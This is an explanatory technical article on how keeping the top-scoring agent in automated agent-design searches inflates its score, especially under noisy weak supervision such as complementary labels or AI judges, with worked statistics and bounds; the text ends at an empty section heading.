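# Selection bias when automated agent design optimizes against noisy oversight scores

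## What happens when many agents are scored noisily and the best one is kept?

In automated agent design, software writes AI agents that engineers would otherwise build by hand. An agent here is a language model plus its prompt, the order in which it plans and checks its work, the tools it can call, and the code that connects them. The model usually stays fixed while a search program varies everything else. The program scores each resulting design, called a candidate agent, on a set of test questions, and somebody then deploys the one with the highest score.

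Keeping the highest-scoring agent introduces selection bias. A score on a limited number of questions depends partly on luck, and lucky agents are more likely to finish first, so the winner's score tends to be too high even if the scoring method is unbiased. The bias is worse when the scores come from weak supervision, for instance from experts who cannot answer a question but can rule out one wrong option, because luck affects such scores more. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, used scores of this kind to search for agents. Their accuracy estimate is right on average for any single agent, but not necessarily for the highest-scoring of many.

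In the example used throughout, a search produces m = 30 candidates and scores each of them on the same n = 88 questions. Each question has K = 4 answer options, and the labels are weak.

### The design loop

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, named the field (ADAS) and introduced a simple algorithm called Meta Agent Search. The search usually starts from an archive of known designs, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A designer model (the "meta agent") reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and then programs it, reviewing its draft twice to make sure the idea is new. The agent then runs on validation questions. If the code fails, the designer gets up to five attempts to repair it. The agent and its score are added to the archive, which the designer reads again before writing the next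 agent. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on ARC, a collection of visual grid puzzles, and 30 rounds on each of four other benchmarks.

Later systems changed how they search but kept the scoring step. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to rewrite workflows, which are fixed sequences of model calls, over 20 rounds. It picks each parent at random with a preference for high scores, and replaces its current best whenever a new workflow scores higher. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents edit their own source code over 80 iterations. The system picks parents roughly in proportion to their scores, with a penalty for those that already have many offspring. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of unrepaired failures and chooses parents by their record on those failures, but after 10 rounds it also selects the candidate with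 the highest validation score.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, reduce this family of methods to one decision: score a proposed change on a finite set of tasks, and keep it if it beats the incumbent, the design it would replace. Some searches build only on a single incumbent, while others keep an archive and may return to a mediocre ancestor. This difference affects how the search explores, but it matters less at the end, since designers typically deploy just one of the agents they evaluated. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) criticises this practice because the discarded agents might have complemented the winner.

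### What a score measures

An agent's true accuracy is the share of all questions of the relevant kind that it would answer correctly. Nobody observes this number, so the search relies on the overseer's score, an estimate of it computed from the available supervision.

If one agent were tested many times, each time on 88 freshly drawn questions, its scores would vary. A scoring method is unbiased if those scores average out to the agent's true accuracy, and the standard error measures how far a single score typically falls from that average. With an ordinary answer key, the standard error for an agent with true accuracy A tested on n questions is √(A(1 − A)/n). For A = 60% and n = 88, this is 5.2 percentage points, so a score of 52% or 68% would not be unusual. With labels that only rule out one of four options, the standard error roughly doubles, according to the variance formula of Yin,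 Ishida and Sugiyama.

Running the same agent several times on the same questions helps only in part. Hu and colleagues did this in their ARC search, averaging five runs per agent, and the AFlow team did too. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are used for scoring. The ARC search used 20. For an agent that solves one such puzzle in ten, choosing 20 puzzles at random can by itself produce a standard error of almost 7 points. The search's best agent led the best hand-made design by less than 6 points on the test puzzles.

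The selection set is the set of questions whose scores decide which candidate to keep. A held-out set contains only questions that played no part in the search or the choice. Whether a set is held-out depends on how people used it, not on its name. To try their ARC agents with other language models, Hu and colleagues took the three that had scored highest on the 60 test puzzles. The test puzzles were a selection set for that choice, so the three agents' accuracies on them, between 12.7% and 13.7%, benefit from luck in the same way that validation scores would.

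### Why fair scores produce an unfair maximum

Suppose two agents guess blindly at yes-or-no questions, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. Each is scored on one question and gets either 0 or 100%, with equal chance. Both scores are unbiased, since each averages 50%. But there is a three in four chance that at least one agent guesses right, so the winner's score averages 75%, even though the winner will still get about half of future questions right.

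A score can be unbiased for an agent chosen before the test, but not for the winner, because which agent wins depends partly on luck and varies from test to test.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, illustrate the point with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. If the analyst picks the top option and believes its estimate, they should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard errors, even though they made no mistake in estimating. If agents' scores had a standard error of 5.2 points, the winner's score would be about 4.4 points too high on average. With 30 equally good candidates instead of three, the excess would be about two standard errors.

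Real candidates differ from this picture because they all answer the same questions and so share some of their luck. An easy set of 88 questions raises every score. This shared luck averages out over easy and hard sets and has little effect on which candidate wins, so the inflation comes from the luck that candidates do not share.

On average, the winner's score is at least as high as its true accuracy, even if the scores are not normally distributed or independent and the candidates are not equally good. To see why, let B be the candidate with the highest true accuracy. The winner's score is never below B's score, and B's score averages B's true accuracy. The winner's score therefore averages at least B's true accuracy, which is at least as high as the winner's own. The winner's average score is strictly higher than its true accuracy whenever chance can change the order of the candidates.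 This argument assumes that the candidates existed before anyone drew the questions. A search that uses earlier scores to write new candidates and tests them on the same questions breaks that assumption and needs separate analysis.

### Inflation, quality and shortfall

People sometimes confuse three separate quantities when they conclude from this effect that picking the top scorer is a bad idea. Inflation is the winner's score on the selection set minus its true accuracy. True gain, which measures the winner's quality, is its true accuracy minus that of the average candidate (or of the agent that the search started from). The shortfall is the true accuracy lost by picking the winner instead of the best available candidate.

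Smith and Winkler also considered three options with evenly spaced values, and varied the gap between them. Their original paper's figures for expected disappointment were far too low when the options differed in value. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced 0.22 with 0.54 for a gap of one standard error, and 0.05 with 0.21 for a gap of two. The table below gives their corrected figures for this inflation and their chances of a correct choice. The other columns are calculated from the same set-up, with the values centred on zero. All amounts are in standard errors.

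| Gap between neighbouring options | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Inflation | Shortfall | Chance that the best option wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 92% |

When there is no gap between the options, the winner's score is most inflated, but picking it loses nothing because no option was better. The shortfall is largest at intermediate gaps, where the options differ enough for a mistake to matter but not enough for the test to tell them apart reliably. In the last row, the winner's score is still too high, but the winner is nearly as good as the best option. In both of the lower rows, the winner's true value is above the average option's, so it was right to pick the top scorer but wrong to take its score at face value. The argument about candidate B also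 shows that average inflation is never smaller than average shortfall, which is true in every row of the table. So if a search has little inflation on average, the candidate it picks is, on average, not much worse than the best one it has already produced.

Zhang and colleagues measured the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent twice on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. During the search, agents that passed a first screening were scored on 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of these but 30.7% of the full benchmark, an inflation of about 7 points. The starting agent, which was not selected for its score, solved 14.0% of the 50 tasks and 14.2% of the full benchmark. The best agent's true gain over the starting agent was therefore 16.5 points, compared with 24 points on the search's scores. Hu and Tang call the difference between two such gains the overstatement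 of the gain, which equals the final agent's inflation minus the starting agent's.

A single run is weak evidence of the size of the selection effect. With 50 tasks, the standard error of the winner's score is about 6.5 points, so a drop of 7 could be bad luck plus a small selection effect. The drop could also understate the effect, since the full benchmark includes the 50 tasks used in the search. The shortfall is unknown because Zhang and colleagues ran only the starting agent and the winner on the full benchmark, and another agent in the archive may have been better. Usually, a held-out test of the winner gives a fair estimate of its inflation and its quality, but measuring the shortfall requires testing the losers as well.

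### Older names for the effect

The effect was known before machine learning and has been rediscovered several times. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it for competitive bidding in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. When several companies bid for the same oil tract, the one that most overestimates the oil tends to win, and so tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. Harrison and March, in a 1984 article on "postdecision surprises", showed that a single decision maker choosing among uncertain options will also be disappointed, even without rival bidders. Smith and Winkler named this version the optimizer's curse in 2006. Hu and Tang relate the effect to the equation breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will reappear in its offspring, and to the inflated effects of website changes that companies adopt after a successful trial. In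 machine learning the standard reference is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They studied the choice among trained models by a score on limited data, and found that practitioners had put too much emphasis on keeping the score unbiased. Low variance matters at least as much, because a search can exploit variance.

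## How noisy is a score built from weak human supervision?

How much variance a search can exploit depends on the labels behind its scores. Yin and colleagues wanted to score AI systems on questions that no single expert can answer, such as a diagnosis that could fall into any of several branches of medicine. A cardiologist may not know which disease a patient has but still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. Yin and colleagues call their method partitioned human supervision, because each specialist judges only one part of the field.

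Each of a question's K answer options belongs to one specialist. For every question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask them whether their option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organisers get an ordinary label, which identifies the answer; otherwise they get a complementary label, which rules out one option and leaves the other K − 1 open. The random pick makes every wrong option equally likely to be ruled out, and the accuracy estimate relies on this. Specialists could bias the estimate by making mistakes or by choosing for themselves which option to reject.

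For their experiments, Yin and colleagues used benchmarks with known answers and drew the rejected options at random instead of hiring specialists. Their results therefore show how noisy weak labels are without human error, which would add more noise.

### From avoided options to accuracy

On a question with a complementary label, all one can check is whether the agent avoided the rejected option. Let q be the share of questions on which it did. An agent that answers correctly always avoids the rejected option. An agent that answers wrongly has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, each equally likely to be the rejected one, so it still avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). For an agent with true accuracy A, the expected share is

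q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1).

Solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, the estimated accuracy is 3q − 2, where q is the share of questions on which the agent avoids the option the label rejects. In the running example, a typical candidate has a true accuracy of A = 0.45, and each of the 88 questions has one complementary label. On average the candidate avoids the rejected option on 81.7% of the questions, or about 72 of them, and 3 × 0.817 − 2 = 0.45. An agent that guesses blindly avoids it 75% of the time, so the raw share makes weak agents look good. The rescaled score corrects this, but it can fall below zero. For example, an agent that avoids the rejected option on only 58 of the 88 questions gets −2%.

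The estimate is right on average, which Yin and colleagues checked on several benchmarks. The closest to the running example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Their test model's accuracy on the full set was 59.5%. Three estimates, each from 120 complementary labels, averaged 59.2%. Each estimate had a standard error of about 9.4 points, compared with 4.4 points for one from 120 ordinary labels. On MMLU-Pro, where they used only questions with ten options, the average was again within a point of the full-set accuracy, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, even with 300 labels each.

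### Where the extra noise comes from

With four options, the formula gives an agent +1 for each question where it avoids the rejected option and −2 where it picks that option, then averages these scores. A right answer always earns +1. A wrong answer earns +1 two times in three and −2 one time in three, which averages zero. A wrong answer's score therefore varies by chance, whereas an answer key would always give it exactly zero.

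The variance of the score is

(A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n = A(1 − A)/n + (K − 2)(1 − A)/n.

The first term on the right is the variance with an answer key, which comes from which questions happen to be in the set. The second is the variance from randomness in how wrong answers are scored. For A = 0.45, K = 4 and n = 88, the second term makes up 82% of the total. The standard error is 12.4 percentage points, against 5.3 with ordinary labels, and a single question can move the score by 3.4 points instead of 1.1.

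Running the agent again on the same questions does not produce new labels, so an agent that repeats a mistake gets the same score for it each time, whether or not the label is right.

Two candidates share this luck only when they give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the label may penalise one and not the other, so much of the extra noise can change the candidates' ranking and adds to the inflation of the winner's score.

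Yin and colleagues also prove bounds on the error that don't assume a normal distribution. For a single agent in the running example, the tighter of their two bounds guarantees with 95% confidence that the score is within 43 points of the true accuracy. The usual normal approximation gives about 24 points, but neither figure applies to an agent selected by a search for the highest score.

### How many weak labels replace an ordinary one

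Dividing the variance with complementary labels by the variance with ordinary ones gives (A + K − 2)/A, or

1 + (K − 2)/A.

This is the number of complementary labels needed to match the precision of one ordinary label. In the running example it is 5.4, so a search would need 479 complementary labels to score candidates as precisely as it could with 88 ordinary ones. The example's 88 complementary labels carry about as much information as 16 ordinary labels.

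The factor is larger for less accurate agents, because chance affects only the scoring of wrong answers. With four options, it is 9 for an agent that guesses at random, 3.2 for one with 90% accuracy, and close to 3 for one that is nearly perfect. A search that starts from poor agents therefore has its noisiest scores at the beginning, when it selects which designs to build on.

Scores built from complementary labels get noisier as the number of answer options grows. EDINET-Bench asks a model to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, and the model that Yin and colleagues tested was right only about a fifth of the time. The standard error of its measured accuracy was 16.5 points with complementary labels and 7.1 points with ordinary ones. By the variance formulas, these figures correspond to about 465 complementary labels and 31 ordinary ones, so the complementary score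 was less than half as precise despite using about 15 times as many labels.

The factor assumes that each complementary label belongs to a different question. Three labels that rule out all three wrong options of the same question identify its answer. In the running example, 264 such labels would identify the answers to all 88 questions and reduce the standard error to 5.3 points. Reaching the same precision with one label per question would take 479 labels. If the specialists' time is the main constraint, it is better to rule out all the wrong options of one question before labeling another.

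### Using the yes answers as well

The labelling procedure also produces some ordinary labels. With four options, a randomly chosen specialist says yes a quarter of the time, so 88 questions yield about 22 ordinary and 66 complementary labels. Yin and colleagues offer two ways to combine the two kinds of label.

One estimator is a weighted average of the accuracies estimated from each kind of label, with weights inversely proportional to their variances. For A = 0.45, the 22 ordinary labels get 64% of the weight, although they make up only a quarter of the total. The combined score has a standard error of 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 if all 88 labels were complementary. The best weights depend on the unknown true accuracy, so in practice they have to be estimated. Estimating them from the same labels introduces some bias into the score, but this bias disappears as the number of labels grows.

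The other method is maximum likelihood, which takes as its estimate the accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable. Here that requires only solving a quadratic equation. The two methods agree closely. On GPQA, with 120 ordinary and 360 complementary labels, both had a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary labels alone. Yin and colleagues prefer the weighted average, which they consider more robust.

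The running example keeps to complementary labels, because Yin and colleagues used only those to guide their agent searches.

### Agent searches guided by weak labels

Yin and colleagues ran two of the search systems from the previous section, AFlow and Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search, which Yin's paper calls ADAS. For GPQA, they used 88 validation questions to guide the search and 458 to test the selected agent. For Math-MC, a set of competition mathematics problems with five options, and Medical Abstracts, which asks for the disease category of a paper's abstract, they used 120 validation questions and 800 test questions. They ran each system with two versions of the score, the raw share q and the rescaled estimate. From each search, they selected the agent with the highest validation score and measured its accuracy on the test questions using the true answers.

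| Benchmark | ADAS, raw | ADAS, rescaled | AFlow, raw | AFlow, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Math-MC | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

In Yin and colleagues' main comparison, both systems beat seven hand-designed agents on all three benchmarks. This is good evidence that a search guided by very noisy scores can find better agents. For agents of this quality, the standard error of a rescaled validation score was about 12 points on GPQA and about 7 on Math-MC. Yin and colleagues report no search guided by an answer key, so it is unclear how much the weak labels reduced the agents' performance.

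The main comparison also shows only the better of the two versions for each system and benchmark. The paper does not specify whether "better" refers to validation or test accuracy. It was probably test accuracy, since raw and rescaled validation scores are on different scales. If so, the choice of which agent to report depended partly on the test questions, and the figures are slightly too high. For two equally good agents on GPQA, this would add at most about 1.3 points on average.

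The winners' validation scores are missing from the paper, so nobody can calculate their inflation from the published results.

### Does rescaling hurt the search?

On GPQA, ADAS did almost 5 points worse with the rescaled score. Yin and colleagues attribute this to noise, since rescaling multiplies the variance by (K − 1)², which they say hurts when the signal is weak. This explanation cannot be right as it stands, because rescaling multiplies the noise and the differences between agents by the same factor.

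Suppose one agent avoids the rejected option on 75 of the 88 questions and another on 72. Their raw scores are 85.2% and 81.8%, and their rescaled scores are 55.7% and 45.5%. Rescaling triples the lead from 3.4 to 10.2 points, but it also triples the standard error of each score, from 4.1 to 12.4 points, so the first agent leads by the same number of standard errors either way. For any fixed set of candidates and labels, the raw and rescaled scores produce the same ranking and the same winner. This is also true when each score is averaged over several runs, as in AFlow, because the rescaling is linear.

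The two versions must therefore have produced different candidates, or scored them with different labels or model outputs. Separate runs of the search would differ in this way even if the score's scale had no influence. The scale could also affect a search that uses the size of the scores and not just their order.

In ADAS it can do so only through the designer model, which reads the scores in the archive. A designer that sees 82% next to an agent may make only small changes, while one that sees 45% may try something more radical. The designer's input does matter in general. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* found that a search did better when the designer saw only the seven initial agents and their scores than when it saw the whole growing archive. But that experiment varied which agents the designer saw, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the scale of their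 scores.

In AFlow, Zhang and colleagues use the scores directly to choose which workflow to modify next. They draw it at random from the three highest-scoring workflows and the initial one. Part of each workflow's chance of being drawn is the same for all, and the rest is proportional to exp(α(s − s_max)), where s is its score, s_max is the highest score and α is a constant. Tripling the gaps between scores therefore concentrates the draw on the highest-scoring workflow, just as tripling α would.

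In an example with three workflows, excluding the initial one, the workflows avoid the rejected option on 75, 72 and 69 questions. If the scores are in percentage points, rescaling raises the leader's chance of being selected from 67% to 85% with the constants in the paper's main text. The pseudocode in the appendix swaps the two constants, which changes the increase to 47% to 66%. If the scores are fractions between 0 and 1, rescaling has a negligible effect, raising the chance from 33.7% to 34.4%.

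AFlow is the system where rescaling has a clear way to affect the search, yet its results differed by at most 0.4 points. The results for ADAS differed by 4 to 6 points, and not always in the same direction. This pattern suggests that most of the difference is ordinary variation between searches. The gaps on Math-MC and Medical Abstracts are more than twice the standard error of the difference in test accuracy, so the selected agents probably did differ in quality. Two searches can easily select agents of different quality when validation scores are this noisy.

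Yin and colleagues also suggest that rescaling helps when agents do well on the weak labels, as on Medical Abstracts. But agents did even better on the weak labels for Math-MC, where rescaling lowered ADAS's result by almost 4 points. One reported result for each combination is too little to support an explanation. Repeating each search several times with both scores would show whether the scale matters, but they leave a systematic study to future work.

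### AI judges with known error rates

Similar arithmetic applies when the overseer is another language model that judges whether each answer is correct. Such a judge makes two kinds of mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If p is the share of an agent's answers that the judge accepts, the agent's accuracy is

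A = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges and shows that its estimate is unbiased if the two error rates are known.

If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the denominator is 0.6, so the correction multiplies the standard error of p by 1/0.6, or 1.67. The corrected estimate's standard error is at least 1.67 times as large as with an answer key, because the judge's mistakes also pull p towards 50%, where a share varies most. In the running example, it rises from 5.3 to 8.9 points, just above that minimum. For an agent with 90% accuracy, it is 2.4 times as large as with an answer key.

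Leaving out the correction would avoid the added noise but keep the bias. This judge would give a candidate with 45% accuracy a score of 47% on average, and one with 90% accuracy a score of 74%. Near 50%, the uncorrected score is closer to the truth on a typical test, because its bias is small and its standard error is only 5.3 points. But the uncorrected score shrinks every difference between agents by 40%, so it would understate the gain from a search.

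The estimator for complementary labels is a special case of the same formula. Checking answers against a rejected option is like using a judge that accepts every right answer but catches one wrong answer in K − 1. With a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1/(K − 1), the formula simplifies to (K − 1)q − (K − 2). The denominator before simplification is 1/(K − 1), which is one third for four options and one fifteenth for sixteen. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and that confidence intervals can widen sharply.

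The table compares these sources of labels for a candidate with 45% accuracy. The last column gives the number of questions each source would have to label for the score to be as precise as one from an answer key for 88 questions.

| Source of labels | Standard error with 88 questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 5.3 points | 88 |
| Specialists, yes and no answers | 8.5 points | 227 |
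| AI judge, 80% sensitivity and specificity | 8.9 points | 246 |
| Complementary labels only | 12.4 points | 479 |
| AI judge, 70% sensitivity and specificity | 13.3 points | 555 |

The figures for AI judges assume that the error rates are known exactly, but in practice people estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that humans have also marked. If the 80% judge's rates come from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the standard error in the example grows from 8.9 to about 10 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes this uncertainty in its confidence interval and proposes a way to divide the human marking between right and wrong answers that shortens the interval.

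If all 30 candidates share one calibration set, a mistake in the estimated error rates distorts all their scores by the same formula. The mistake can make every score too high or too low, but it doesn't change their order as long as the estimated sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Sharing the set makes sense only if the judge is equally reliable for every candidate, a condition that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance.

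The same paper considers an alternative, PPI++, which starts from human marks on an agent's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts on further questions to reduce the variance. It does not require the judge to be equally reliable for every agent. But in a search with 30 candidates, people would have to mark answers from all 30, and weak supervision is meant for cases where human marks are scarce.

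## How much of the winning agent's score is luck?

In the running example, a single score has a standard error e of 12.4 percentage points with complementary labels and 5.3 with an answer key. The amount of luck in the winner's score depends on e, the number of candidates m, and how much the candidates really differ. The formulas below assume the candidates existed before anyone drew the questions, so they fit the first round of a search better than later rounds on the same questions.

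### When all the candidates are equally good

Suppose all 30 candidates have a true accuracy of 45%. Whatever the winner scores above 45% is then luck. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, all with standard error e, the winner's average inflation is

inflation = e × κ_m,

where κ_m is the average of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for it:

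κ_m = m ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the density of a draw at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The highest draw is x when one draw lands at x and the other m − 1 fall below it, and any of the m draws can be the highest. The last two columns of the table apply the integral to the running example.

| Candidates m | κ_m | √(2 ln m) | Inflation, complementary labels | Inflation, answer key |
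|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 12.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 19.0 points | 8.2 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 25.3 points | 10.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 31.0 points | 13.3 points |

A search over 30 identical agents with 45% accuracy would, on average, report a winner at 70%.

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 30 to 100 adds less than 6 points. It also falls slowly with the number of questions, since e shrinks only with the square root of n. Quadrupling the labels to 352 would halve the inflation to 12.6 points, about the same reduction as cutting the search to four candidates. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) tracks the same effect question by question. If the winner's points are added up instead of averaged, the first quarter of the questions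 accounts for half of the total surplus due to selection.

A normal approximation may be inaccurate for 88 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) accepts it above about 100 questions, while *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred. The maximum depends on the upper tail, where the approximation is weakest. The exact inflation is easy to calculate here because the number of questions on which a candidate avoids the rejected option follows a binomial distribution. For 30 independent candidates it is 23.9 points, compared with 25.3 from the normal formula, a small difference relative to the size of the effect. The normal formula is slightly too high because a candidate cannot avoid the rejected option more than 88 times, which shortens the upper tail.

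### A ceiling that does not need independence

The third column of the table gives a ceiling: the average inflation is never more than e√(2 ln m), however the candidates' errors are correlated. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) has a short proof. Let X₁, …, X_m be normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation at most e, let M be the largest of them, and let δ be any positive number. Since exp(δM) is one of the terms exp(δXᵢ), it cannot exceed their sum. Each term averages at most exp(δ²e²/2), a standard property of the normal distribution, so exp(δM) averages at most m exp(δ²e²/2). The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, and therefore

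δ E[M] ≤ ln m + δ²e²/2.

Dividing by δ and setting δ = √(2 ln m)/e gives E[M] ≤ e√(2 ln m).

The bound holds even if the candidates' errors are dependent. It also holds if the candidates differ in quality, because the winner's error is at most the largest error among them. In the running example, the bound is 32.3 points.

The proof also works without normality if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, as they do for any score with a limited range. With four options, each question contributes either +1 or −2 to the score. Hoeffding's lemma lets us replace a single question's standard deviation with half of that range, 1.5. The ceiling becomes (1.5/√88) × 2.61, or 41.7 points. This guarantee is weak, but it covers any 30 candidates fixed in advance. de la Pena and colleagues state a similar bound that uses the largest eigenvalue of the errors' covariance matrix. With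 positively correlated candidates, that eigenvalue can be many times any single candidate's variance, which would make the bound nearly useless. An intermediate step of their proof shows that the largest single variance is enough.

As an estimate the ceiling is poor. Hu and Tang point out that for four candidates it gives 1.67 where the true value is 1.03. It is still 28% too high for 30. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks on graphs, quotes a more accurate formula for independent errors:

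κ_m ≈ √(2 ln m) − (ln ln m + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln m),

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For 30 candidates it gives 2.11, close to the exact 2.04. The leading term is the ceiling itself, so for very large m independent errors are about as bad as errors can be.

### Splitting the lead into quality and luck

Real candidates differ. Let their true accuracies be normally distributed around a mean μ with standard deviation s. A candidate's score X is its true accuracy A plus an independent normal error with standard deviation e, so scores vary with variance s² + e². The shrinkage factor is the part of this variance that comes from real differences:

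h² = s²/(s² + e²).

If a candidate's score is X, its true accuracy is on average

μ + h²(X − μ).

Statisticians call this the posterior mean. To prove the formula, let R = (A − μ) − h²(X − μ) be the part of the candidate's quality that it leaves unexplained. Substituting X = A + ε, where ε is the error, gives R = (1 − h²)(A − μ) − h²ε. The covariance of R with X is (1 − h²)s² − h²e², which is zero by the definition of h². For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so R averages zero whatever the score was. R also averages zero for the winner, because the search chose the winner using only the scores.

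On average, therefore, a share h² of the winner's measured lead over μ is real, and the rest is luck. The scores are normal draws with standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²), so the winner's average lead is σκ_m. The table shows the results for 30 candidates with μ = 45% and s = 5 points, so about two thirds of the candidates have true accuracies between 40% and 50%.

| | Complementary labels | Answer key |
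|---|---|---|
| Standard error e | 12.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Shrinkage factor h² | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Winner's average lead | 27.3 points | 14.9 points |
| Real part of the lead | 3.8 points | 7.0 points |
| Lucky part of the lead | 23.4 points | 7.9 points |

With weak labels, the winner scores about 72% on average, but its true accuracy is about 49%. With an answer key, it scores about 60% and its true accuracy is 52%. The noisier search shows almost twice the lead but produces a worse agent, so comparing search methods by their leads on their own selection sets is unreliable.

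The lucky part also equals e√(1 − h²)κ_m, the form Arbuzov (2026) gives in *Decision System Engineering*. When h² = 0, this reduces to the formula for equal candidates. Real differences of 5 points are small compared with the noise, so they reduce the luck in the weakly labelled winner's score only from 25.3 to 23.4 points.

Raising the number of candidates, m, from 30 to 100 would add only 0.9 points to the winner's true accuracy, but 5.3 points to its inflation. The ratio of real improvement to luck is the same at every m, because both are multiples of κ_m.

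All these figures are averages over many searches. In a single search with weak labels, the winner's lead typically differs from the 27-point average by 6 or 7 points.

The split also depends on the shape of the distribution. Agent designs may not be normally distributed, since a search can produce many similar agents and one that is far better. Suppose 29 candidates have an accuracy of 44% and one has 72%. The standard deviation is again about 5 points, so h² is still 0.14. But the best agent would win about 60% of such searches, and the winner's average true gain would be about 16 points instead of 4. A shrinkage factor calculated from the variances alone would badly undervalue that winner. It would overvalue the winner if the outliers were a few broken designs, because they increase s, and with it h², without adding any better agents.

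### Errors that the candidates share

So far we have assumed that the errors are independent, but all 30 candidates answer the same 88 questions, so their errors may be correlated. Suppose each candidate's error is c + ηᵢ, where c is the same for all candidates and ηᵢ is specific to candidate i. Because c does not affect which candidate wins, the standard deviation of the ηᵢ, e_η, replaces e in the formulas for inflation and for the split. If every pair of candidates' errors has correlation ρ, then e_η = e√(1 − ρ).

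The variance of the difference between two models' scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Testing both models on the same questions therefore makes the comparison more precise, without adding questions, if the covariance is positive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) predicts a positive covariance even between unrelated models, because they tend to do poorly on the same questions.

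Weak labels remove most of this advantage. Suppose two candidates' patterns of right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5. With an answer key, the errors in their scores also have a correlation of 0.5. With complementary labels the correlation is lower, because Yin and colleagues' scoring rule adds noise that two candidates share only when they choose the same wrong option. If two candidates who are both wrong choose the same option only as often as chance predicts, one time in three, the correlation falls to 0.09. If they choose the same option 60% of the time, it is 0.34.

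For 30 equally good candidates, sharing questions in this way lowers the inflation from 10.8 to 7.7 points with an answer key. With complementary labels, the inflation falls from 25.3 to 24.1 points if wrong options coincide by chance, and to 20.5 if 60% of joint mistakes are identical. With s = 5 points and chance agreement, the winner under complementary labels leads by 26.2 points, of which 4.0 are real, while the winner under an answer key leads by 12.8 points, of which 8.2 are real. Treating the errors as independent therefore understates how useful the answer key is.

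Some pairs of candidates have more correlated errors than others, since two rewrites of one prompt share more mistakes than two unrelated designs. *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) shows that a common component can still be separated cleanly when each error has the same total covariance with the whole group. A comparison rule in *On the cover time of the emerging giant*, often called Slepian's lemma, covers the general case. If all the pairwise differences in one set of mean-zero normal errors have smaller variances than those in another set, the first set has the smaller expected maximum. The average inflation is therefore at most τκ_m if the difference between any two candidates' errors has a standard deviation of at most √2 × τ. These standard deviations can be estimated from the search's records of each candidate's score on each question.

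The common error c averages zero over many sets of questions, but it still affects the reported score. In the example above, a set of 88 questions moves the average of all 30 scores by about 4 points up or down with either kind of label. In a single run, the winner's inflation is its lucky lead plus that shift.

Errors shared across judges have the opposite effect from errors shared across candidates. Arbuzov considers a leaderboard on which several AI judges score each of 20 equally good models. If a judge is too generous to every model, the winner stays the same. If the judges all like the style of one model, that model gains an unfair lead, and adding more judges with the same taste does not remove it. Arbuzov measures overstatement in log-odds, a scale on which 0 corresponds to 50% and 1 to 73%. In this example, a single judge overstates the winner by 2.09. Ten judges with unrelated tastes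 reduce this to 0.66, but ten whose tastes have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and no number of such judges could reduce it below 0.89. Repeated scoring therefore reduces e only to the extent that the errors in the new judgments are independent of the earlier ones.

### Gains measured against an incumbent

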